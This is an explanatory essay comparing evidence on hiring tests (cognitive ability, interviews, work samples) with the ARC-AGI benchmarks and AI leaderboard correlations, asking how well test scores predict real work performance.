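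The researchers suggest that work has changed. The older data came mainly from manufacturing jobs, where supervisors could rate the amount and quality of each worker's output. Ratings now often include teamwork and helping colleagues, which cognitive tests predict less well.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, find this hard to reconcile with the older finding that the tests predict better in complex jobs. If they do, the correlation should have risen as the US economy moved towards complex work. Both trends could be real if reasoning now matters more for the technical part of a job but that part makes up less of the overall rating. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and testing it directly would require separate ratings of technical work and teamwork in both periods.

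### The case for larger corrections

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) make the most forceful reply to Sackett's group in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They reject the premise that employees in concurrent studies vary nearly as much as applicants. Employers often validate a test they already use or have used before. Some of the best candidates turn down the offer. Staff also become more alike after hiring, because firms dismiss weak performers during probation and promote strong ones out of the job. Researchers may not report any of these factors.

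Ones and Viswesvaran would therefore look at the scores themselves. Hunter compared the spread of scores in each sample, as given in the GATB manual, with the spread in the working population and found a large difference. Ones and Viswesvaran think Sackett's group set aside this measurement because it did not fit an assumption about how much range restriction there could be.

Hunter's comparison exaggerates the restriction if the people who apply for one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. In response, Ones and Viswesvaran cite a 1994 study by Sackett himself, which found that the spread among applicants for a particular job was only about 10% smaller than in the general working population. A researcher could shrink Hunter's figure by 10% and still make a substantial correction.

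They also point to older research in which concurrent and predictive studies gave similar raw correlations. In one large review of clerical jobs, which Cucina and Hayes cite, the averages were 0.21 and 0.23. If concurrent studies were much less affected by range restriction, their raw correlations should have been noticeably higher.

Ones and Viswesvaran recommend corrected figures well above 0.51, based on a newer formula for cases where the employer selected staff on something other than the test. For professional and managerial jobs, the average raw correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.58 under the traditional correction and 0.74 under the newer one. For semi-skilled jobs, 0.21 becomes 0.40 and then 0.56. Cognitive ability would then easily be the best predictor in the table, although the correlations for other methods would also rise if researchers corrected them as generously. Ones and Viswesvaran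 also argue that caution doesn't justify leaving out a correction, because a deliberately low estimate is still biased and might push employers towards newer methods with little evidence behind them.

Oh and colleagues make the narrower criticism that range restriction in a concurrent study can be severe under certain conditions. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, for example when a firm hires the top tenth of applicants on a measure that correlates above 0.70 with the test, but they think it implausible that the average study meets such conditions.

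Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce on different grounds. The GATB was a career guidance tool, and the people who took it at an employment office could have gone into almost any job, so in a sense the workforce was the applicant pool. Someone helping a jobseeker choose an occupation might reasonably use the larger correlation, even though it would mislead a firm choosing among applicants for the same post. Cucina and Hayes also dispute that the problem was new, because a National Academy of Sciences committee had discussed it in 1989. The committee reported its own analyses of the GATB studies in the National Academies' *GATB Validities*.

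But Cucina and Hayes also weaken part of the case for Hunter's 0.67. They found that most of the GATB jobs were entry-level and that only 4% of the studies covered jobs requiring a college degree. People also judge their own cognitive ability poorly, so they are unlikely to have sorted themselves into jobs by it. No one has given a good explanation for why the employees in each job would be so alike in cognitive ability.

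### What newer data suggest about the correction

Sackett, Berry and colleagues present the most useful new evidence in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*. They repeated Hunter's method on raw data from a later set of GATB studies, with about 38,000 people, roughly as many as in the older set. They then took off 10% because applicants to a single job span a narrower range. The estimated spread among applicants was only 6% larger than the average spread among employees, compared with the 50% Hunter had found.

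The older data may not support Hunter's figure either. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2019 reanalysis of hundreds of the original technical reports that put the spread of employees' scores at 0.77 of the workforce's. With the 10% allowance, this becomes 0.86. The table below shows the traditional correction for each estimate, using the same raw correlation of 0.28 and rating reliability of 0.60.

| Source of the estimate | Employees' spread as a share of applicants' | Corrected correlation |
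|---|---|---|
| Hunter's original figure | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Hunter's figure with the 10% allowance | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 2019 reanalysis of the older studies | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 2019 reanalysis with the allowance | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Newer GATB studies with the allowance | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| No range restriction | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The newer formula that Ones and Viswesvaran prefer would raise every figure except the last. Even so, both checks on Hunter's number suggest milder restriction than he found, and 0.38 to 0.41 seems a better guess than 0.51 for medium-complexity jobs in these data. That range is somewhat higher than the 0.36 obtained with no correction. The critics are probably right that some restriction exists, but Hunter probably overestimated it, as Sackett's group argues.

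Sackett and colleagues also answer the argument from similar raw correlations. No employer in the GATB studies used the test to select staff, so comparing the concurrent and predictive studies in that collection cannot show what happens when an employer does. In a 1984 review that separated these cases, the average raw correlation for cognitive tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer used them. Using the tests to hire does seem to lower the correlation, though the differences are modest.

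Ones and Viswesvaran had also suspected that this century's studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting new tests, who would benefit if cognitive tests looked weak. Sackett and his co-workers added more studies and compared those that found an advantage for a new test with those that found none or did not look for one. The correlations for cognitive ability did not differ between the two groups. Studies supplied by consultants also gave results similar to those in the searchable literature. These checks were preliminary, but they make the suspicion less likely to be correct.

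In *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023), Schoen disagrees with both sides and argues that employers should not use corrected correlations at all, because real hiring always involves measurement error and range restriction. The uncorrected correlation is the better guide to how closely a test will match supervisors' ratings of the people a firm hires, but it is a worse guide to how much the firm gained by testing, since that depends on the applicants it rejected.

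The critics have not conceded, and six of them, including Cucina, Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports continued use of the tests in both hiring and admissions.

### Supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests

Most of the correlations above use supervisors' ratings as the outcome measure. Cucina and Hayes argue that these ratings leave out much of what cognitive tests predict. Their best evidence comes from a separate set of studies that Hunter had collected, and it avoids the dispute over range restriction because they corrected only for unreliable outcome measures. In those studies, cognitive ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people) and at 0.49 with hands-on performance tests (11 studies, 3,281 people).

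In a hands-on test, an employee carries out a task from the job while a trained observer checks off each step. In the US Army's Project A, a large research programme of the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio. Cognitive ability had raw correlations of 0.43 with soldiers' core technical proficiency and 0.47 with their general soldiering proficiency. Its correlation with a measure drawn from supervisor and peer ratings was only 0.15, even after correction for range restriction. But the two proficiency measures also included written tests of job knowledge, so some of the high correlation may arise just because people who do well on one written test do well on another.

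Sackett and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between maximum and typical performance. A soldier with an observer watching will probably try his hardest for half an hour, whereas a supervisor's rating covers a year and depends on effort and reliability as well as skill. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests capture only people's best efforts. Researchers often tell participants that the results are for research only, which gives participants little reason to try their hardest. Personality measures also predicted the Army's proficiency scores, with a correlation of about 0.25.

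Under both readings, a reasoning test can predict fairly well whether someone can do a task but only weakly what their boss will think of them. Researchers face a similar choice with AI models, whose work they can judge by the results of particular tasks or by users' overall opinions. Cucina and Hayes give an unusual example of how much the outcome measure matters. In data on nearly 15,000 people, reasoning scores had a corrected correlation of 0.27 with accuracy in firing a handgun at a stationary target, slightly higher than this century's estimate for overall job performance.

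For an employer that does rely on ratings, cognitive ability tests now seem to add little to a good set of other methods. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods: cognitive ability tests, biographical data, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests, in which applicants say how they would handle a described problem. Leaving out cognitive ability reduced the combined score's correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the revised ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that leaving the tests out generally reduces predictive validity little or not at all. Leaving them out also substantially reduces the gap between the rates at which employers hire Black and White applicants, because average scores differ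 more between those groups on cognitive tests than on the other methods.

### Abstract reasoning and acquired knowledge

Cognitive ability tests usually mix two kinds of question. Some test fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Others test crystallised ability, which draws on what a person has learned, such as the meanings of words. Brainteasers are closer to the fluid kind. If puzzles predict job performance poorly because they are abstract, fluid tests should predict it less well than crystallised tests.

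The evidence on this is mixed. Earlier research, including a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, found that crystallised ability was the better predictor of grades, training and job performance. *Human Cognitive Abilities*, a larger meta-analysis from the University of Minnesota, covered 1,030 studies with almost three million people and found no major difference. It also classified tests by a new scheme, because researchers had been inconsistent about which tests they counted as which kind. That inconsistency may explain some of the disagreement, since misclassifying a test could create a difference or hide one. The larger study probably deserves more weight, and its results suggest that being abstract does not by itself make a test much worse at prediction.

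An electrician's vocabulary and understanding of wiring regulations are both acquired, but only the understanding of regulations is directly useful at work. Tests of such job knowledge have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance in the revised ranking. The figure for cognitive ability tests is 0.31, and only 0.22 in studies from this century.

Cognitive ability and job knowledge are related, because people who reason well tend to learn a job faster. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between the two, and warn that an employer who replaces cognitive tests with knowledge tests is still testing cognitive ability without realising it. Job knowledge correlates with performance at 0.40, so if cognitive ability helped at work only by helping people acquire job knowledge, it should correlate with performance at about 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20. This is very close to the estimated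 correlation of 0.22, which supports their warning.

The same calculation also favours the knowledge test for experienced applicants. When two predictors correlate with each other at c and with performance at a and b, the best combination of them correlates with performance at:

R = √((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

If job knowledge tests correlate 0.40 with job performance, cognitive ability tests correlate 0.31, and the two correlate 0.50 with each other, then their combined correlation with performance is 0.42. Adding a cognitive ability test to a job knowledge test therefore raises the correlation by only 0.02, and by almost nothing if the figure for cognitive ability is 0.22. These results are rough because the inputs come from different groups of people and were corrected in different ways. But they suggest that employers who can test applicants' job knowledge have less need to test their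 cognitive ability.

Many employers can't use work samples or job knowledge tests because they hire school leavers who will learn the trade after they start. Sackett and colleagues say cognitive tests remain the best available predictor of performance in training, but add that, as of 2023, nobody had re-examined those correlations for the same problems with range restriction. Cognitive tests are also ready to use and cheap to give to thousands of applicants, whereas a structured interview takes up an interviewer's time for each one.

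### Why job-specific methods do well

Most of the top methods in the revised ranking have content tailored to the job. Psychologists have long distinguished signs from samples. A sign is a trait, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness, that the employer thinks will help with the work. A sample is a piece of the work or something like it. Sackett and colleagues interpret their results as support for samples. They count structured interviews as a less direct kind of sample, because candidates answering a question such as "tell me about a time when" describe their past behaviour in situations that will come up again in the job.

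Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, think that the format matters less than the match between what the test measures and what the outcome measure records. Interviews can measure almost anything, and in their view a structured one, with fixed questions and a scoring guide, predicts well when its designers have studied the job and written questions about the skills and habits that supervisors later rate. A structured interview could still predict badly if the questions covered the wrong things, which would help explain why the correlations for structured interviews vary so much.

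In one of their examples, the same situational judgment test about dealing with people predicted students' performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at those that emphasised basic science.

Personality questionnaires show a similar effect. When the questions ask how applicants behave at work instead of how they behave in general, the revised correlation with job performance rises from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability and from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion. Someone who is lively with friends may be quiet in meetings, where the employer sees them. Biographical questionnaires also fit the argument. Their average correlation is 0.22 when they are scored according to a theory of what should matter and 0.38 when they are scored from past data. But the two kinds do about equally well at predicting ratings of the specific behaviour that the theory was about.

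This argument is risky because almost any high correlation can look like a good match afterwards. A fair test would judge the match first and then check whether it predicted the correlation. Hough and Oswald report one such test, whose result counted against their argument. In a 2022 meta-analysis of narrow abilities, which are more specific than general mental ability, Nye and colleagues found that matching the ability to the job's tasks made no substantial difference to the correlation. They suggested that their measures of performance were too broad for such narrow abilities. If so, a numerical reasoning test might predict how well an accountant handles figures but be poor at predicting a rating of the accountant's overall work.

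A match can also raise a correlation for reasons that have little to do with the work. Hough and Oswald mention likability, which can affect both an interviewer's score and a supervisor's rating, so that the interview appears to have predicted performance. This may explain some of structured interviews' lead over cognitive tests, since nearly all the evidence uses supervisors' ratings. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare how well the two methods predict the same employees' scores on hands-on tests.

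## ARC-AGI, an abstract puzzle test for AI

ARC-AGI is the closest AI equivalent of the fluid ability tests that some employers give applicants. Its puzzles require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns and almost no acquired knowledge. Hiring research on such tests suggests that being abstract doesn't by itself make ARC-AGI a poor predictor of real-world competence. But researchers have rarely compared its scores with how well models do useful work, even though the best scores on its newest version rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months.

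### Chollet's case for measuring learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first set of puzzles in 2019 alongside a paper called "On the Measure of Intelligence". AI researchers had often treated skill at a particular task, such as playing the board game Go, as a sign of intelligence. Chollet objected that developers can give a program this skill by writing their own knowledge of the game into it or by having it play millions of practice games. The program may beat every human at Go but be unable to learn a simple card game.

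Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Employers give reasoning tests to school leavers for a similar reason.

A test of this kind needs tasks that are new to everyone who takes it, and it should assume only knowledge everyone has. Chollet's puzzles therefore avoid language and facts and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another.

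### A puzzle from the first version

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. One published puzzle begins with the pair below, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black.

```
Before           After
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
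. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

In one ARC-AGI puzzle, the rule is to turn black squares yellow wherever green completely encloses them, counting green squares that meet at a corner as joined. The test-taker has to work this out from pairs of grids showing the squares before and after the change. In one pair, two black squares turn yellow, and each has green squares above, below, left and right. That pair also fits a simpler rule, which is to colour a black square yellow if its four neighbours are green. Other pairs rule this out because they contain larger green outlines whose inner squares touch each other and still turn yellow. Where an outline has a gap, the squares inside stay black. The test-taker then has to get every square of a new grid right.

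People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from this version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help with new puzzles.

### Unexplained games and the scoring of actions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder, often by requiring several steps in sequence. The average puzzle takes people about five minutes.

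ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a square. The official prompt contains no instructions beyond the fact that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to experiment to find out what the keys do and what the shapes are, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan a way to get there. Each game has several stages, and later stages combine what the model had to learn in earlier ones.

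The foundation scores models by how many actions they need, because a system that tries everything until something works has not learned efficiently. If the human baseline for a stage is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that stage is:

(h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that beats the baseline earns a small capped bonus. Later stages count for more. In a game with five stages, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three stages at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three stages, it scores 10%.

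The percentages therefore differ from the share of games a model can solve. A model that finished every stage of every game but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 8%. So would a model that matched the baseline on stages worth 8% of the total and failed the rest. The first model would seem much more useful for work where extra attempts take little time or money.

A score of 100% is well above the average person's. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each stage comes from the middle of the group who completed that stage, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

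### From 20% to saturation

Progress on the first version was slow. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought the larger change. ARC Prize tested an early one, o3, in December 2024 and wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that people would have to update their intuitions about AI capabilities.

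By the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% on the second version, according to ARC Prize's review of that year. Seven months later, several models scored above 90%. The table below draws on ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
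| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | No score |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

When the third version came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. By November the leading models scored close to the maximum on it, but smaller models still scored much lower. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on the first version and 2.6% on the third.

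Which model scored higher also depended on the version of the test. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the second version but only about a quarter as high on the third. Some of that gap came from how ARC Prize ran the models.

### The dispute over the software setup

A model plays the games through software called a harness, which shows it the grid, carries out its moves and controls how much of the history it can see. In July, the official harness kept a record of the model's moves and brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

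OpenAI argued that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every turn. It reran the model on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This score is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from a separate, harder set of private games.

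Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

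OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

The right score depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The standard harness suits comparing models under identical conditions. The 99.9% is probably more useful to a buyer who wants to know what Astra can do in practice, since OpenAI's products also keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Hiring tests are similar, in that an applicant's result depends on whether the employer allows notes. Changing the harness does not make the games more like a job.

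### What ARC Prize concluded

With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of stages, and 51.7% fewer per stage on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need more trial and error than people even after learning to solve the games. Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order.

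OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation called the result meaningful progress towards general ability, but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Much real work lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the benchmark's games.

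### Do higher scores go with more useful models?

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize nevertheless argues that the benchmark is relevant to real work because the games and real-world tasks both involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Work samples are also usually justified by their resemblance to the job, but these games resemble real work far less closely. Filing a tax return, for example, involves ambiguity and planning, but it mostly requires knowing the tax rules.

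A second argument, from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, is that the first version was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when leading models began to reason about new problems, and that the same advance later made coding agents commercially successful. If so, the puzzles gave useful early warning of a change in the whole field. But this was a single event, and it provides little evidence about whether the higher-scoring of two models on sale at the same time will do better work.

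The third version's low early scores were a poor guide to how useful the models were. In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1% on its games, yet the foundation described coding agents such as Claude Code as having considerable commercial success. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their results on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that the two measures followed different patterns, and a model with a higher ARC-AGI score was not necessarily ahead on LMArena. They concluded that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict which models people prefer.

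That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The chart compares only a few models, and any correlation below 1 can leave some pairs in the wrong order. Small samples also make correlations very uncertain. The usual 95% interval comes from converting r to artanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. A hypothetical correlation of 0.3 across ten models would have an interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is compatible with both a misleading test and a very good one.

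LMArena is also a limited outcome measure. Votes show which answer a visitor liked, and visitors may reward a pleasant style or miss an error. A model could do excellent work on a week-long programming project without winning many votes on short questions. The study by Dhar and colleagues gives reason to doubt that ARC-AGI predicts popularity, but it is weaker evidence about whether ARC-AGI predicts good work.

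### What two models can show

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the leading models of September 2026, both averaged 65% when the research group Epoch AI graded them on tasks from its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize lists no score for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's comparison table leaves the entry blank, so we can't tell from these two models whether a higher ARC-AGI-3 score goes with better performance at work.

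Fable 5.1's missing score could be almost anywhere between the scores of related models. Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had reached around 20% by July, before version 5.1 came out, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in November. On the second version of ARC-AGI, where Astra and Fable 5.1 both have scores, Astra led by 95% to 90%.

Even a complete set of scores from two models could not establish a correlation. Two points always lie on a straight line, so r is exactly 1 or −1, or undefined if the models tie on either measure. The tie is also uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the number of tasks as 11. If we assume that the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points. An observed tie could therefore easily hide a true difference of 10 points in either direction.

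The pair counts against a simple version of the ranking claim, that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score will always do visibly better on real tasks. It is still consistent with a modest correlation, which allows many exceptions.

However, one model is enough to show that near-perfect play in unfamiliar games does not prove a model can do a researcher's job to an acceptable standard. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, yet Hong and colleagues write that an employee who submitted its work would have had every task rejected or sent back for revision. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that it still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

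Which of two models does better can also depend on the type of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as law and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. A single ARC-AGI score can't predict both the model's overall rank and its weakness in software engineering.

### Training for the format

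Chollet designed the puzzles to defeat memorisation, but a developer can prepare a model for them without knowing any of the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a method in which the developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the results with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. A secret test puzzle will then probably resemble several that the model has practised, so the model needs much less of the ability to handle novelty that the test is supposed to measure.

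Job applicants can rehearse brainteasers too, but not millions of them. This kind of training also depends on checking answers automatically, which is easy for grid puzzles and hard for most office work, so puzzle-style tests are among the easiest to train for.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but Gemini referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour scheme. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much the material raised the score, and since many of the puzzles are public, Google could have collected them along with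 the rest of the web.

For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Early tests suggested that this was necessary. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model was the same throughout, so the harness had added a strategy for certain games and no general ability to learn new ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later got existing models to 99% on the public games by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). That method is more general, but the 99% is still a score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

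Claude Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after the games' format was public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said he would expect this if the model had trained on games of that genre.

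Kamradt replied that one bad game might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Familiar mechanics are also a poor test of how a model handles novelty. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller. Most likely, some of the improvement was general and some was specific to the format, but a single private benchmark can't show how much of each there was. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

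### Whether trained abilities carry over

Training for a test can teach useful skills. A student who prepares for a mathematics exam learns some mathematics, and a model that practises thousands of unfamiliar games might learn to explore, keep track of what it has tried and abandon a bad theory. Those habits would help it figure out a company's undocumented software.

Ning made a version of this argument. He expects developers to train hardest for ARC-AGI-3 at first, then for a growing range of awkward cases, until models can handle abstract problems more widely. He compared this with coding, where developers began with short exercises such as HumanEval, moved on to programming contests and eventually produced agents that work on real projects. The comparison is encouraging, but HumanEval problems already involve writing code, which is part of the job itself, whereas few jobs involve working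 out the rules of a game made of coloured squares.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check of whether the leap on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a broad new ability. If it did, Astra should have improved in most areas with room for improvement. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with Sol's 18.1%, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, compared with Sol's 37.3%. But it gained only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, where Sol scored 72.7%, and 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, where Sol scored 59.9%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

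The gains were therefore uneven. OpenAI also trained Astra specifically for professional work, which could by itself explain the rise on AutomationBench. A developer could test whether puzzle practice helps by training two otherwise identical models, only one of which practises ARC-style games, and comparing them on jobs that neither has practised. No developer seems to have published such an experiment.

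## What leaderboard scores predict about other tasks

ARC-AGI is a single, unusual test. Public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models on a dozen or more benchmarks, so researchers can check how well scores on one test predict scores on another. The predictions are often very good when the models differ widely in ability. These correlations are the best evidence that benchmarks measure something beyond skill at the specific questions they contain.

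### One factor behind many scores

Researchers usually study such correlations with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. In its simplest form, it assumes that each model has a general level of ability, and that its score on any benchmark depends partly on this level and partly on something specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the general level. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis does the reverse, finding the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If some benchmarks correlate more closely than a single factor predicts, researchers can add another factor for whatever else they share.

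Finding a general factor doesn't explain why it exists. Among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, arithmetic scores, vocabulary and long-jump distances all rise with age, so a factor analysis would find a strong general factor. But that factor would be little help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds can jump further.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford applied factor analysis to a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same software. Zhu copied the scores on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Eight of the benchmarks, including GPQA, test academic knowledge, scientific coding, reasoning over long documents and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four economic because they imitate paid or agentic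 work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done on a computer's command line. In the other two, the model deals with simulated customers.

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results come from those. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with one another.

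Zhu set four hypotheses, one in two parts, and the threshold each had to meet. According to the file timestamps, Zhu did this 59 minutes before data collection.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variance that the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Passed |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of the factor's variance | 50.5% | Passed |
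| Adjusting for date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| Economic benchmarks have a factor of their own | A separate factor remains after adjusting for date | Only one factor remains | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | The improvement is reliably above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Reliable overall; three of the four improve reliably | Passed |

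The second and third rows are the two parts of one hypothesis. The fall missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, which means little, especially since its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24.1 points, well over the threshold. Zhu also acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of an earlier study. The data are too limited to show how much of the factor's dominance comes from release date.

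### Release dates and model size

Newer models tend to be better at everything. The general factor therefore reflects real improvement, but its link to release date affects which comparisons the 0.79 can support. Zhu explained 46% of the variance in economic scores using only release timing and model scale. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%.

A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of one another, and needs to know how well benchmarks agree once date is held constant. A rough estimate is possible if one factor accounts for all the correlations. Each benchmark then has a loading of √0.79, or 0.89. The factor correlates with release date at about 0.69, so each benchmark should correlate with date at about 0.89 × 0.69 = 0.61. Removing the effect of date from two benchmarks leaves a correlation of:

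(0.79 − 0.61²) / (1 − 0.61²) = 0.67

If two models come from the same period, the one that scores higher on one benchmark would then also score higher on another about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for two models of any age. The figure would be even lower for a buyer comparing only the leading models, because of range restriction.

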